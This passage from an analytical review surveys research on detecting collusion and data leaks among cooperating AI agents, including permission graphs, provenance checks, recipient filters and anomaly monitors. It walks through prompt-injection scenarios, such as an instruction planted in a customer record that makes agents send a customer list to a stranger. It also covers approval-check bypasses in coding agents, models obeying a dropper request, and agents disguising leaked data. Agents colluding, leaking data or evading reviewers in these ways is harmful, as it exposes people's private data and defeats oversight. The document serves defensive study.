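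Setting the threshold to zero fixes this, because every meeting then produces an arrow. If policy separates customer data from external communication, the cross-domain test finds both routes out. But the distances then no longer affect which arrows are drawn.

Another option is to count all the actions of both agents when they share a file, as the theory already does for messages. This would probably catch the route through Calendar, but it might still miss the one through Outreach, because Records and Report both work entirely inside the company and the distance between their resources could fall below the threshold. Parisel acknowledges that keeping direct influence across domains below the threshold doesn't rule out paths through other agents. It seems safer to draw an arrow for every meeting and then judge the permissions along the whole path.

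The cross-domain test can also raise alerts that have little to do with collusion. Suppose a Weather agent writes forecasts to a file that a Marketing agent reads, and Marketing can both read customer records and send external email. Weather's effective autonomy then includes everything Marketing can do, and an arrow connects the two agents, so the test reports the pair even though Marketing holds both permissions by itself. Parisel acknowledges this limitation, but the example never uses the test because the example company has no separated domains. The alert may still be useful, because an instruction hidden in a forecast could steer Marketing. But the company also needs to fix Marketing's own permissions, which disconnecting Weather wouldn't do.

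Effective autonomy can even combine permissions that no data path connects. Suppose a Scheduler agent writes a task list for two other agents, Payroll and Newsletter. Payroll can read salaries, Newsletter can email outsiders, and neither can write anything that the other agents read. Scheduler's effective autonomy includes both reading salaries and sending email, so the cross-domain test can report Scheduler and Newsletter even though the salaries cannot reach Newsletter. Parisel presents effective autonomy as a worst-case measure, so some alerts of this kind are to be expected.

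Nobody knows how many there would be in practice, because Parisel tested no real deployment. The evidence is one worked example with ten invented agents and 18 invented resources, and Parisel leaves the precision of the results to future work. Computing the graph should be easy. With 200 agents and 50 actions each, a program would compare at most about 100 million pairs of actions. Keeping the resource tree, the sensitivity labels and the list of approvals accurate would take far more work.

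### AuthorityLens

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) start from outcomes instead. They list things a system might do, such as deleting a file outside its workspace, and work out which groups of people, agents or both can bring each one about. They keep only the minimal groups, meaning those that could no longer bring about the outcome if any member were removed.

In the four-agent company, two minimal groups can get customer data to an outside address: {Records, Calendar} and {Records, Report, Outreach}. Both routes need Records, so taking away its database access would stop the leak. Taking away Outreach's email would still leave the route through Calendar.

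Chen and colleagues calculate three measures from the minimal groups:

- System Authority is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can bring about at all.
- Authority Separation is the smallest number of participants that can produce an outcome, averaged over the outcomes that are possible.
- Principal Authority is a score for each participant. For each outcome, the participant gets 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal group that includes it, or 0 if there is none. The score is the average over all listed outcomes.

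For the customer-data outcome alone, Authority Separation is 2. Records and Calendar each score 1/2, while Report and Outreach each score 1/3.

The researchers applied these measures to 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. They used 599 outcomes, covering files, networks, identity, software delivery and other areas. Here are some of the results:

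| Configuration | Possible outcomes (of 599) | Average participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 552 | 1.993 |

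Giving Codex full access adds only two outcomes. The main change is that the agent no longer needs anyone else. When it has to ask for approval, it can produce 318 outcomes alone and 279 only together with the user, so its Principal Authority is (318 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.764. With full access, it can produce all 599 alone, so its Principal Authority is 1.

OpenCode's Plan and Build settings allow exactly the same outcomes, even though Plan blocks ordinary file editing by the main agent. Under Plan, that agent can still run shell commands, which can also change files, and it can delegate work to other agents that have the same shell access. Gemini CLI's Plan setting removes shell access, which cuts the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

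### More agents, or more checks?

Adding an agent can have opposite effects on security. Chen and colleagues call it replication when the new agent can do alone what another agent could already do alone, and separation when it now takes both agents to do it. OpenCode's Explore agent, whose job is to look through code, adds no check because it can produce all 537 outcomes by itself, just like the main agent. The assistants that Codex starts during a task also add no check, because they have the same permissions as the original.

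If the four-agent company added an Archive agent with the same permissions as Records, taking away Records' access to the database would no longer stop the leak, because Archive could copy the data into notes instead. If the company required a reviewer to approve every write to notes, the smallest group that could leak data would grow from two participants to three.

A required reviewer can also have powers of its own. In one Codex setting, a language model replaces the user as reviewer, and that reviewer can produce 134 of the 599 outcomes without the main agent.

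A reviewer is necessary only if an agent cannot act without going through it. Chen and colleagues found ways in both Codex and OpenCode for a command to avoid the check that should have sent it for approval. In Codex, a sandbox still prevented the agent from deleting files outside its workspace without approval. OpenCode does not sandbox shell commands, so its agent could delete a file outside the workspace without approval. The researchers reported these findings privately to OpenAI and OpenCode in September 2026.

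They could have missed other routes. A missed route can make the count of possible outcomes too low and the estimate of how many participants an outcome needs too high. A company might then believe that an action needs two participants when one can do it alone.

The measures also count every reviewer in full, even one that is careless or easily influenced. According to the paper, people accept most permission prompts. A language model that reviews another agent's requests might be misled by what that agent writes, which Parisel calls decision manipulation. Gemini CLI needs 1.993 participants on average in Yolo mode with model review, but if one planted instruction can sway both models, this may offer little more protection than needing one.

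## How common are dangerous combinations in real software?

Researchers have searched for dangerous combinations on a large scale, first among phone apps and more recently among add-ons and tools for AI agents. Their scans flag many combinations, but close examination confirms far fewer, and even those show only that harm is possible.

### Pairs of agent skills

A skill is an add-on for an agent, containing written instructions and often scripts. An agent can use all its installed skills in the same session, so installing two skills combines their permissions, much as connecting two agents does.

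In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to download all 5,128 skills that their program found in ClawHub, a public registry, and obtained 1,520. They had logged 286 of the failures, and a second attempt recovered 269 of those, which suggests that faults in the download program caused most of the failures. Nobody has checked whether the other missing skills resemble the ones in the sample.

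A program then searched each skill's text and code for telltale strings to decide which of eight capabilities the skill had. A web address or the phrase "call an API" was enough to count as outbound network access. This method catches many capabilities, but it can also count a line of documentation as working code. When a language model relabelled 50 of the skills, its agreement with the program averaged a Cohen's kappa of only 0.17. For reading files, kappa was 0.03, barely better than chance.

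The researchers listed ten forbidden combinations, which they call patterns. They set aside 869 of the 1,520 skills because each matched a pattern on its own. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, of which 47,075 (22.25%) matched at least one pattern. The last column of this table shows how many of 20 sampled matches a human auditor judged to be real risks.

| Pattern | Capabilities needed | Matching pairs | Real risks, of 20 |
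|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | read files, outbound network | 33,708 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | read environment settings, outbound network | 17,808 | 5 |
| Credential theft | use credentials, outbound network | 13,568 | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | use credentials, read files, outbound network | 6,996 | 5 |
| System reconnaissance | read system details, outbound network | 2,968 | 3 |
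| Privilege escalation | read environment settings, start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
| Persistent backdoor | write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | outbound network, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | use credentials, outbound network, start programs | 779 | 2 |
| Reverse shell | inbound network, start programs | 56 | 1 |

Adding up the counts of matching pairs would count some pairs more than once, because some patterns contain others. Every pair that matches the lethal trifecta also matches data exfiltration and credential theft, so it appears in all three rows. This version of the trifecta omits Willison's requirement of untrusted content. Every dropper is also a persistent backdoor, and every case of lateral movement is also credential theft. The column adds up to 78,878 matches for 47,075 pairs. Removing the three longer patterns (lethal trifecta,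 dropper and lateral movement) wouldn't change the number of flagged pairs.

For the audit, two language models assessed each of the 200 sampled matches, and then a person made the final decision. A match passed if the skills really had the capabilities and the risk was plausible. Of the 200, 39 passed. After weighting each pattern by how often it occurs, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2% of all matches are real risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

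That is a share of matches, not of pairs. It implies about 14,400 real matches. Every risky pair has at least one real match, so if the estimate is right, no more than about 6.8% of the pairs can be risky. The researchers' own estimate is 4.05%, or about 8,600 pairs, but it assumes that the share of real risks is the same for pairs as for matches.

The auditor saw the models' verdicts before deciding and never overruled them in the 159 cases where the models agreed. The models may have been right every time, or their verdicts may have influenced the auditor. The sample included only flagged pairs, so the audit can't measure how many risky pairs the program missed.

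### What happened when models had the skills

A dropper is a program that downloads another program and runs it. Wang and colleagues tested 13 pairs of skills that matched this pattern, all including the same popular note-taking skill. They directly asked models to download and run a script. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 trials and the command to run the script in 36 of them. In a stricter rerun with nine trials per model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused, and Claude Opus 4.7 issued the download command eight times but never tried to run the script. The researchers recorded the commands but didn't check whether they would have worked.

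It would be easy to conclude that the pairs of skills were dangerous in Haiku's hands. But a control experiment on six models from other companies points to the request itself. The researchers kept the request the same and changed only the skills:

| Installed skills | Model complied |
|---|---|
| none | 17 of 18 |
| the note-taking skill alone | 12 of 18 |
| its partner alone | 11 of 18 |
| an unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
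| the dropper pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied most often when they had no skills, though this control measured only their written replies and didn't include Haiku. The Claude models also had a command shell in every trial, and a shell can download and run a program without any skill. The trials therefore show which models obey a harmful request, but they don't show that combining two skills led to harm.

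In another 81 trials, the models received abstract descriptions of paired capabilities instead of real skills. They attempted a forbidden action in 17 trials, but in none of the 27 where the instruction was hidden in other content.

### AgentRaft's 57%

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, report that 57.07% of potential chains of tool calls exposed sensitive data without authorisation. They were looking for an agent that sends more than it should. In their example, a user asks an agent to send a payment date and amount to an auditor, and the agent includes the credit card number and security code. They define the over-exposed data as

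D_over = (D_sent − (D_needed ∪ D_intended)) ∩ D_read

In words, it is everything the agent read and then sent on, apart from what the task needed or the user meant to share.

The researchers collected 6,675 tools from an online marketplace to find the most common uses, but did not test them all. They built four agents for those uses, with 121 functions in total. To generate the chains, a program first linked two functions whenever one's output had a suitable format for the other's input. A language model then removed links that made no sense. Finally, a search listed every route without loops from a function that reads user data to one that sends data to a third party, which gave 608 chains.

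For nearly every chain, a language model wrote five prompts that told the agent to carry out the chain's steps and named the data to send. The user data was invented and, by design, included personal details that the prompt didn't ask for. The researchers then recorded what reached the final tool, and three language models voted on whether each extra item was necessary.

A manual check of 400 prompts found that 97.5% of the items judged excessive really were. However, AgentRaft had already flagged all 400 prompts, so the check doesn't measure how often it would flag a prompt where nothing went wrong.

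The agents over-exposed data in 347 of the 608 chains (57.07%) and on 1,158 of the 3,035 prompts (38%). In an affected chain, an average of about 3.3 of the five prompts led to over-exposure, so the same agent with the same tools sent too much data on some prompts but not others.

These percentages don't measure how often real leaks happen, because the prompts were written to get the agent to follow each chain, and a chain that users need every day counts the same as one they would never need. They also don't measure misbehaviour by several agents, because each test involved only one.

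The result is still relevant to the four-agent company, because it makes the careless quarterly summary more plausible.

### Paths between phone apps

Researchers studied much the same problem on phones years earlier. Android runs each app in its own sandbox with its own permissions, but lets apps send messages to one another. An app that can read the user's contacts but can't use the internet could pass those contacts to an app that can.

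*XManDroid* (Bugiel, Davi and colleagues, 2011) modifies Android to block such paths while the phone is running. It keeps a graph with a node for each sandbox and an edge for each communication link it has allowed. When one app tries to contact another, XManDroid checks whether the new edge would complete a path the policy forbids. Under one rule, an app with access to the user's location must not communicate with an app that has network access. XManDroid thus combines the path check and the permission check, since its rules concern permissions but its edges come from communication that apps have actually requested.

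Shared storage caused the same problem as the company's notes file. Almost every app uses Android's own services, so a single node for Android would have connected nearly all of them. Bugiel and colleagues therefore gave each service and each shared database its own node. They also tagged every row of a shared database with the apps that wrote to it. When an app reads the contacts database, XManDroid leaves out rows written by apps that the reading app isn't allowed to communicate with. The company could do the same with its notes file, so that Calendar could still read the meeting times but not the rows that Records had written.

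XManDroid stopped all seven attacks that the researchers built to test it. In one, an app signalled to another by changing the phone's volume. In a trial with 20 students, XManDroid refused 98 of 3,824 requests, or 2.6% (the paper's table gives 3.0%, which doesn't match its own counts). Some of the refused requests may really have broken the policy, so 2.6% is not the false-alarm rate.

The graph's edges have no direction and it doesn't track data inside an app, so a forbidden path shows only that two apps are connected, not that the user's location has travelled between them. XManDroid also couldn't monitor ordinary files or internet connections between apps. The group's later system, described in *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* (2012), added monitoring for both.

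### DIALDroid and 110,150 apps

In *Collusive Data Leak and More* (2017), Bosu, Liu and colleagues searched for leaks between apps without running them. They used their tool, DIALDroid, to analyse 110,150 apps, of which 100,206 were popular apps from Google Play and 9,944 were known malware.

Comparing the code of every pair of apps would have taken far too long, so DIALDroid analysed each app once. It looked for places where the app sends out sensitive data in a message, and places where the app passes data received in a message to a sink. It then used a database to match senders with receivers. The code analysis took about 6,340 hours of computing time, and the matching took 82 minutes. DIALDroid couldn't finish analysing 5.7% of the apps in the time allowed.

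For the Google Play apps alone, it found the following pairs:

| What happens to the sensitive data | Sending apps | Pairs of apps |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver lacks permission for it and passes it to a sink | 33 | 16,712 |
| The receiver lacks permission for it, with no leak to a sink found | 62 | 1,032,321 |
| The receiver has permission for it and passes it to a sink | 21 | 6,783 |

Bosu and colleagues call the pairs in the first and third rows collusive data leaks, whether or not the leak is intentional. The two rows contain at most 23,495 pairs in total. If we count each app as a possible sender and a possible receiver, 100,206 apps form about 10 billion pairs, so DIALDroid flagged roughly one in 430,000.

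Even that number depends heavily on what counts as a sink. Across the full set of apps, 97% of the sinks in these leaks were the phone's log or an app's stored settings, neither of which sends data off the phone. When the researchers counted only web connections and text messages, the two rows shrank to 325 and 19 pairs, or about one pair in 29 million.

Bosu and colleagues also picked ten flagged pairs at random and read their code. In five, the receiving app declared that it accepted more kinds of data than it could handle. One app, for example, expected a file path but would have received the phone's identification number. Such an app might crash or do nothing, so the flagged leak wouldn't happen. DIALDroid had found 22 of 24 known leaks on standard test cases, with no false alarms. Ten pairs are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that false alarms are more common on real apps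 than on test cases.

### Was anyone colluding?

The researchers write that it was extremely hard to tell what the developers had intended. Some evidence suggests carelessness. An Android app can address a message to a specific app, or it can describe an action and let any app that offers to handle it receive the message. Two apps built to work together could use the first kind, but all the messages DIALDroid flagged among the Google Play apps were of the second kind. One app that gives Muslim prayer times sent out the user's location in such a message, and 1,540 other apps could have accepted it. It seems unlikely that their developers had all agreed to this.

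Other cases look more suspicious. In three pairs, both apps came from the same developer, and one sent the user's last known location to the other, which had no permission to read it. A developer might do this to split a sensitive task between two harmless-looking apps, but it could also result from sharing code without thinking about permissions. Known malware made up 9% of all the apps but sent the data in 52% of the collusive leaks. That makes some deliberate misuse more plausible, but it doesn't show that any particular pair was working together.

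The apps may also share code that neither developer wrote. Taylor (2017) describes "intra-library collusion", in which a library (ready-made code that many developers include in their apps) sits inside several apps on one phone and combines their permissions. The developers need not know about each other. Agents could have the same problem. If Records and Outreach both installed the same malicious skill, it could read customer data through one and send it out through the other. A reviewer who lists only the agents might miss the shared skill.

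### From possible combinations to confirmed harm

Here are the three large counts side by side:

| Study | Possible combinations | Flagged | Closer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, skills | 211,575 pairs | 47,075 | 39 of 200 sampled matches were plausible risks |
| Lin and colleagues, tool calls | 608 chains | 347 | 97.5% of items judged excessive really were, in flagged prompts |
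| Bosu and colleagues, Google Play apps | about 10 billion pairs | at most 23,495 leaking to a sink | in 5 of 10 sampled pairs, including some with no sink, the receiver couldn't handle the data |

None of the three studies counts cases in which a real user lost data, so none confirms that a combination caused this harm. The first two columns also include many combinations that would never arise, because most pairs of apps are never on the same phone and most pairs of skills are never in the same agent.

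The share of flagged pairs is about 100,000 times higher for skills than for apps. The two scans cover different software and also require different evidence. The skill scan flags a pair if the two skills have the relevant capabilities, while DIALDroid also requires a path through the code of both apps and a message that the receiving app is declared to accept. This is consistent with the case of the ten readers and eight senders, where a list of permissions alone produced mostly false alerts.

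Blasco, Chen and colleagues (2017) first apply quick logical rules to find sets of phone apps that could collude, then run the slower data-flow analysis only on those sets. A company with many agents could do the same by running the permission check on every group of agents and the path check only on the groups that fail.

Sorting alerts by sender would also help. The million pairs in which the receiver lacked permission but no data leaked to a sink came from 62 sending apps, so fixing those apps would clear them all. If Records puts customer data in a file that 40 agents can read, the company should start with what Records writes rather than with 40 separate alerts.

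Code analysis is harder to apply to agents. An app's code is fixed until its next update, so DIALDroid could examine each app once and rule out most of the possible links between apps. In a sample of about 21.8 million possible links, only 0.57% carried sensitive data. An agent's code usually can't rule out much, because the model chooses which tools to call and what to put in each call as it works. If Outreach has a customer's phone number in its context, its code may not prevent it from putting that number in an email.

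Testing can show that an agent sometimes leaks, but a test that finds no leak is weaker evidence than an analysis of an app's code that finds none. In AgentRaft's tests, different prompts for the same chain gave different results, and Haiku, Sonnet and Opus responded differently to the same request. A company that replaces the model behind Outreach would need to repeat its tests, even if the agent's tools and permissions stayed the same.

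## How can harmful coordination be told from ordinary teamwork?

A team of agents that reads customer records, summarises them and writes to customers has to move data from a source to a sink, so its ordinary work leaves the same kind of path as a leak. Suppose an employee asks the four agents on two days to send a customer called Priya her March invoice. On the first day, they send it. By the second day, somebody has planted an instruction in the complaints field of Priya's record, and the agents send the whole customer list to a stranger instead.

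| | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | send Priya her March invoice | send Priya her March invoice |
| Route | customer database → Records → notes → Report → Outreach → outside | the same |
| Label on Outreach | customer data | customer data |
| Data sent | one invoice | forty customers' names and phone numbers |
| Recipient | Priya | a stranger |

If all outside addresses share one node, the two data-flow graphs are identical and the path check flags both emails. Giving each address its own node would change only the name of the last node. The permission check can't tell the two days apart either, because the agents had the same settings on both. The company could exempt Outreach's emails from the rule, but then the list would also go out unflagged.

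A detector therefore needs information that the graph leaves out, such as what the task required, who may receive each piece of data, how the agents usually behave, or how good the result was.

### Comparing events with the task

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents AuthGraph, which builds two graphs for each task. One records what the agent did. The other, the authorisation graph, sets out which tools the task needs, in what order, and where important values must come from. A language model writes the authorisation graph from the user's request and the list of available tools. It is given no emails, web pages or other outside content at this stage, so instructions planted there can't influence the graph.

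In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference. A hotel listing contains a fake flight code, EVIL-123, and an instruction to visit a web page. The authorisation graph requires the flight code to come from the flight search. AuthGraph checks the results of that search, doesn't find EVIL-123, and detects the attack, even though booking a flight was part of the task. It also blocks the visit to the web page, which the task didn't need.

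To make the comparison, AuthGraph lines up the agent's tool calls with the planned steps and applies three checks:

- Once the agent has finished the planned steps, AuthGraph blocks any further call to a tool that the plan doesn't include.
- If an unexpected call comes earlier, a language model judges whether it is a harmless extra, such as looking at the user's calendar.
- If the tool is allowed, AuthGraph checks where the values in the call came from. It searches for the exact text first and asks a language model only if that fails.

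The researchers tested AuthGraph on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a similar benchmark with more open-ended tasks. These are the results with GPT-4o as the agent's model, where "tasks completed" refers to runs without an attack:

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% |
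| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% |

Checking where a value came from made a large difference, as 18% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without that check. AuthGraph reduced task completion more with the smaller model GPT-4o-mini, where the share of AgentDyn tasks completed fell from 50% to 37%. It also nearly doubled the time per task on AgentDojo.

Some tasks cannot be fully planned in advance, such as replying to whichever emails are urgent. For that task, AuthGraph extends the authorisation graph after the agent has read the emails, so the planning model sees outside content after all. A list written beforehand limits which tools the new steps may use, but an instruction planted in an email could still influence how the agent uses them.

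All these tests used one agent at a time, and Wang and colleagues say that the current design doesn't cover tracking information between agents. In the company, Outreach takes orders from Report and never sees the employee's request. If AuthGraph treated Report's message as the user's request, it would count a stranger's address in that message as authorised. To prevent this, the system would have to send the original request along with the task, in a form that the agents couldn't edit.

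The planted instruction causes another problem because it is in the same customer database as Priya's real address. If the authorisation graph requires only that the address come from the database, the stranger's address passes. AuthGraph doesn't claim to handle attacks that corrupt an approved source. The company could reduce this risk by accepting addresses only from the database's email field and requiring the Records agent to look up only the customer named in the request.

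### Checking who receives each value

An agent may be allowed to share a value with one recipient but not with another. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, therefore ask whether a particular recipient may receive a particular value. They tested teams of agents on 485 scenarios from the AgentLeak benchmark in business, finance, healthcare and law. Each scenario's policy lists the fields an agent may disclose.

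The researchers ran every scenario with six arrangements of agents and otherwise kept the setup the same. The share of scenarios with an unauthorised disclosure anywhere barely changed, staying between 60.6% and 62.8%. What changed was how often a protected value reached an agent that the larger arrangement had added:

| Arrangement | Scenarios in which a value reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| Two agents | 0%, since there were no added agents |
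| One coordinator and six workers | 34.4–38.6% |
| Four, seven or ten agents, all connected | 43.1–47.8% |
| Seven agents in a hierarchy | 49.9–52.2% |

The agents passed these values on during their ordinary work, without an attacker. However, the policy counted every added agent as unauthorised, so the table measures how far data spreads, not how often a real company would object.

The software framework running the agents also mattered. In the hierarchy, values that could reach an added agent only through another agent did so 60.3% of the time with LangGraph, but only 2.8% of the time with AutoGen. Ogundoyin and Ikram suggest that this is because an AutoGen agent has to repeat the value in a new message at each step, while LangGraph keeps earlier information in a shared state. Two companies with the same influence graph could therefore see very different amounts of data travel along it.

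The researchers also built a filter called RECONS. It looks for protected values in what agents write, checks whether the recipient may have them, and disguises or removes any that the recipient may not have. They compared it with a filter that removes every protected value it finds, and with a version that uses a list of permitted fields but ignores the recipient:

| Filter | Unauthorised values that got through | Authorised values that got through |
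|---|---|---|
| Remove everything found | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| Permitted fields, any recipient | 29.81% | 100% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS is clearly better than removing everything, but most of the improvement comes from simply having a list of permitted fields. Checking the recipient stopped only about half a percentage point more of the unauthorised values, and it blocked a few authorised ones. The evidence is also limited, because the test contained only 303 authorised values, in 10 of the 405 scenarios. The paper reports that none of these authorised values got through even without a filter, which is strange because nothing should have stopped them.

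In 95.5% of the cases where an unauthorised value got through, the filter had never found the value, so RECONS could not consider the recipient. The filter did worst on information that depends on context, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy. It let through 55.7% of those values, compared with 23.3% of values with a recognisable format, such as account numbers.

RECONS would also have trouble with the two emails, because it would apply the same rule whether Outreach was writing to Priya or to the stranger. It identifies a recipient only when one agent messages another or reads from shared memory. Sending an email is a tool call, and for tool calls RECONS uses only the list of permitted fields. The company could extend the filter to read the address, which is in the tool call.

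Labels that list permitted readers can express the same idea. Suppose each customer's record has a label naming that customer as its only permitted reader outside the company. Priya's invoice may then go to Priya, but the combined records of forty customers may not go to anyone outside, because no customer appears on all forty labels. The path check would allow the first email and flag the second. This works only if Report and Outreach handle the invoice separately from other customers' data. If the notes file already contains Ben's complaint, the file's label will also block Priya's invoice.

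Ogundoyin and Ikram also tried a stricter rule, which blocks a value if the recipient could pass it to somebody unauthorised, whether or not that happens. This rule blocked 14 of 17 disclosures that the policy allowed. The sample is small, but the result illustrates how a rule based only on possible routes can stop a lot of ordinary teamwork.

### Looking for unusual patterns

Listing every legitimate flow takes work, and a company may not know them all. It could instead look for behaviour that differs from what its agents normally do.

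*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph whose nodes are agents and tools and whose edges are messages and tool calls. Language models examine the nodes and edges for signs of trouble, such as planted instructions. The system also compares routes through the graph with a library of attack paths. A language model drafts this library from the agents' settings, and security experts correct it. The researchers chose not to treat every unexpected route as an attack because that would raise too many false alarms.

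One SentinelAgent case study closely resembles the two emails. An email assistant normally handles an automatic reply by passing data from the inbox through a Classifier agent and a Responder agent to the outgoing mail tool. An attacker's email can use the same route to make the assistant send false information in the user's name. SentinelAgent identified the attack from evidence such as the instructions in the incoming email, the content of the reply and an unauthorised recipient. It also detected an attempt to steal private information through the assistant. A person decides when a route matches the library but nothing along it looks abnormal.

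The other case study used Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents from Microsoft. There, SentinelAgent detected a request for a summary that contained hidden code for sending data out. The researchers staged all these attacks, and two case studies are too few to show how often the system would flag ordinary replies.

*GUARDIAN*, by Zhou, Wang and Yang, looks for an unusual agent among several that discuss the same question over multiple rounds. The graph has one node for each agent in each round, with edges from the agents whose previous answers it read. Each node holds a list of numbers that represents the text of the agent's answer. A neural network compresses the graph and then tries to reconstruct it. The method treats whatever the network reconstructs poorly as unusual, so nobody has to label answers as good or bad. The method then removes the most unusual agent before the next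 round.

The tests covered false statements that spread from one agent to the others after a model made a mistake or an attacker inserted an error. On maths problems with four GPT-3.5-turbo agents, where the errors were the models' own, GUARDIAN raised the team's accuracy from 34.6% to 56.2%. Depending on the test, between 8.32% and 30.67% of its detections flagged an agent that had done nothing wrong. With seven agents, accuracy fell to 45.5%, below the 53.2% achieved by a simpler version that ignored earlier rounds.

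*G-Safeguard* (2025) uses a graph neural network, a model that combines information about each node with that of its neighbours. It learns from labelled examples, which can be hard to get. It was tested against attacks through prompts, tools and memory, with the agents arranged in chains, trees, stars and random networks. The detector could also be used on larger teams without retraining.

Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*, avoid training by looking for particular social patterns. An auditing agent reads each message and marks it as support, a challenge or neutral information. Agents are the nodes, and the marked messages are weighted edges. One pattern is a group whose members endorse one another and attack anyone who disagrees. GroupGuard gives such a group C the suspicion score

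S(C) = α × loyalty(C) + (1 − α) × aggression(C)

Loyalty is the total weight of the supporting edges inside the group, divided by the number of possible edges between its members. Aggression measures how strongly the group challenges outsiders who disagree, and α sets the balance between the two.

When a score is high, GroupGuard gives the suspected agents multiple-choice questions that malicious and harmless agents answered differently in simulations. It cuts off an agent's outgoing messages only if the agent's answers confirm the suspicion.

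In the main tests, two of five agents worked together to make the team give wrong answers to maths, general-knowledge and coding questions. GroupGuard's average detection accuracy ranged from 71.2% to 88.0%, depending on the attack and the model, compared with 70.5% to 86.0% for G-Safeguard. If accuracy counts each agent separately, a detector that never accused anyone would score 60%. Against groups that faked a consensus, GroupGuard's graph of the agents' messages scored 63.4% on its own, and questioning the suspects raised this to 83.2%.

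GUARDIAN's and GroupGuard's results provide little evidence about detecting leaks, because an agent can leak data while giving correct answers. In the company, the only message between agents is Report's summary for Outreach, which GroupGuard would probably mark as neutral information. Without endorsements or attacks, it would have no group to flag. GUARDIAN was tested on agents that all had the same job, whereas Records and Outreach would write very different things even when working normally.

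Rarity is an unreliable sign of harm. The company might legitimately send its full customer list to an auditor once a year, which would look unusual. If Report put customers' phone numbers in its message to Outreach every week, the detector would learn to treat that harmful behaviour as normal. Scores like these seem better suited to ranking alerts for an analyst than to deciding which emails to block.

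### Measuring the loss to the group

*Colosseum* judges a team by the result it achieves. The agents have a shared goal, written as a function that gives every possible combination of their choices a score:

F(x) = Σ fₖ(x_Sₖ)

Here x is the full combination of choices. Each fₖ scores one part of the problem and depends only on the choices of the agents in the set Sₖ. The group's loss is F(x*) − F(x), where x* is the best possible combination.

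Suppose three agents choose meeting times for three departments that share a room, and each agent gets points for how many people can attend. The best timetable gives the first two agents 18 points between them and the third agent 12, for a total of 30. If the first two secretly agree to take the best times, they gain 2 points between them, but the third loses 8, so the total falls to 24.

Agents can also lose points through mistakes, so a loss doesn't prove collusion. The auditor needs to know how well the same agents do when nobody is colluding. If they average 27 points in honest runs, poor planning accounts for about half of the 6-point loss. The auditor can also check who gained, since ordinary mistakes are less likely to keep favouring the same two agents.

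This approach works when a company can write down the goal and calculate the best result, or a good estimate of it. That is often possible for timetables, delivery routes and budget allocations. It is much harder for a summary of customer complaints, because many different texts would be acceptable and no formula ranks them. *Colosseum* argues that nobody can reliably identify or measure collusion without an explicit shared objective as a baseline.

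A leak may also leave the score unchanged. In the attack that Peters-Gill and colleagues staged, the user had asked for a summary on Slack, and the leak was an extra email. If the four agents sent Priya her invoice and also sent the list to a stranger, a score based on whether Priya got her invoice would still be perfect. The company could subtract points for every unauthorised disclosure, but to define which disclosures are unauthorised, it would need the same kind of policy as the tests based on tasks and recipients.

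### Which agents were responsible?

Suppose the company has established that the second email was a leak. The path shows that Records, Report and Outreach carried the data, but not which of them had any sign that something was wrong. An agent's presence on the path is weak evidence that it took part in harmful coordination, because agents in Ogundoyin and Ikram's tests often passed protected values to unauthorised agents with no attacker involved. He et al. also allow for failures in which no single agent is at fault.

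It is hard to tell what a language model knows, but an investigator can find out what information each agent had and how it responded. The best place to start is the text in the agent's context at the time. Outreach had little reason to object if Report only told it to send the attached list to "our new mailing partner". If Report also mentioned that the recipient had no right to the data, Outreach is harder to excuse.

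The investigator should also trace the stranger's address, which may have travelled by a different route than the customer data. In this case it came from the complaints field, and Records copied it into the notes file. SentinelAgent similarly traces an attack back to the point where it entered the system. If the address had first appeared in Outreach's own output, someone would need to explain where Outreach got it.

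Changes an agent made to the data can also help distinguish harmful coordination from teamwork. An agent that copies a list into a message may be doing its job, but one that encodes the phone numbers or describes the list as an invoice seems to be hiding the transfer. Even then, the agent may have been following a planted instruction to disguise the data, so this evidence shows that the agent was actively involved but not whose aim it served.

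An innocent question can draw out protected information, so an agent that asked for data it didn't need may not have been taking part in harmful coordination. Ogundoyin and Ikram scripted conversations in which one agent sometimes asked another to confirm a particular value. Those turns disclosed the protected value 25.9% of the time, compared with at most 2.7% for any other kind of turn.

Rerunning the task can provide stronger evidence. The company could give Outreach the same message in a test system that can't send real email, adding that the recipient isn't allowed to have customer data. If Outreach now refuses, it probably passed the list on unwittingly the first time. If it sends the list anyway, it would at least have gone along with the leak knowingly. The company could also rerun Records without the planted instruction. If Records then retrieves only Priya's invoice, the instruction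 probably caused it to copy the list.

One rerun isn't enough, because a model can produce different output from the same input. With the randomness setting at zero and a fixed seed, Ogundoyin and Ikram got identical content for only 84.0% of events. The investigator should therefore run each version many times and compare how often the leak occurs.

Test questions like GroupGuard's could give some evidence of an agent's general tendencies, but they can't show why it sent a particular email. Tao and colleagues also warn that malicious agents may learn to imitate normal behaviour. An agent's written reasoning may help if the agent explicitly writes that the transfer is forbidden and then makes it anyway. Reasoning without such an admission proves much less, since it may omit what actually influenced the choice.

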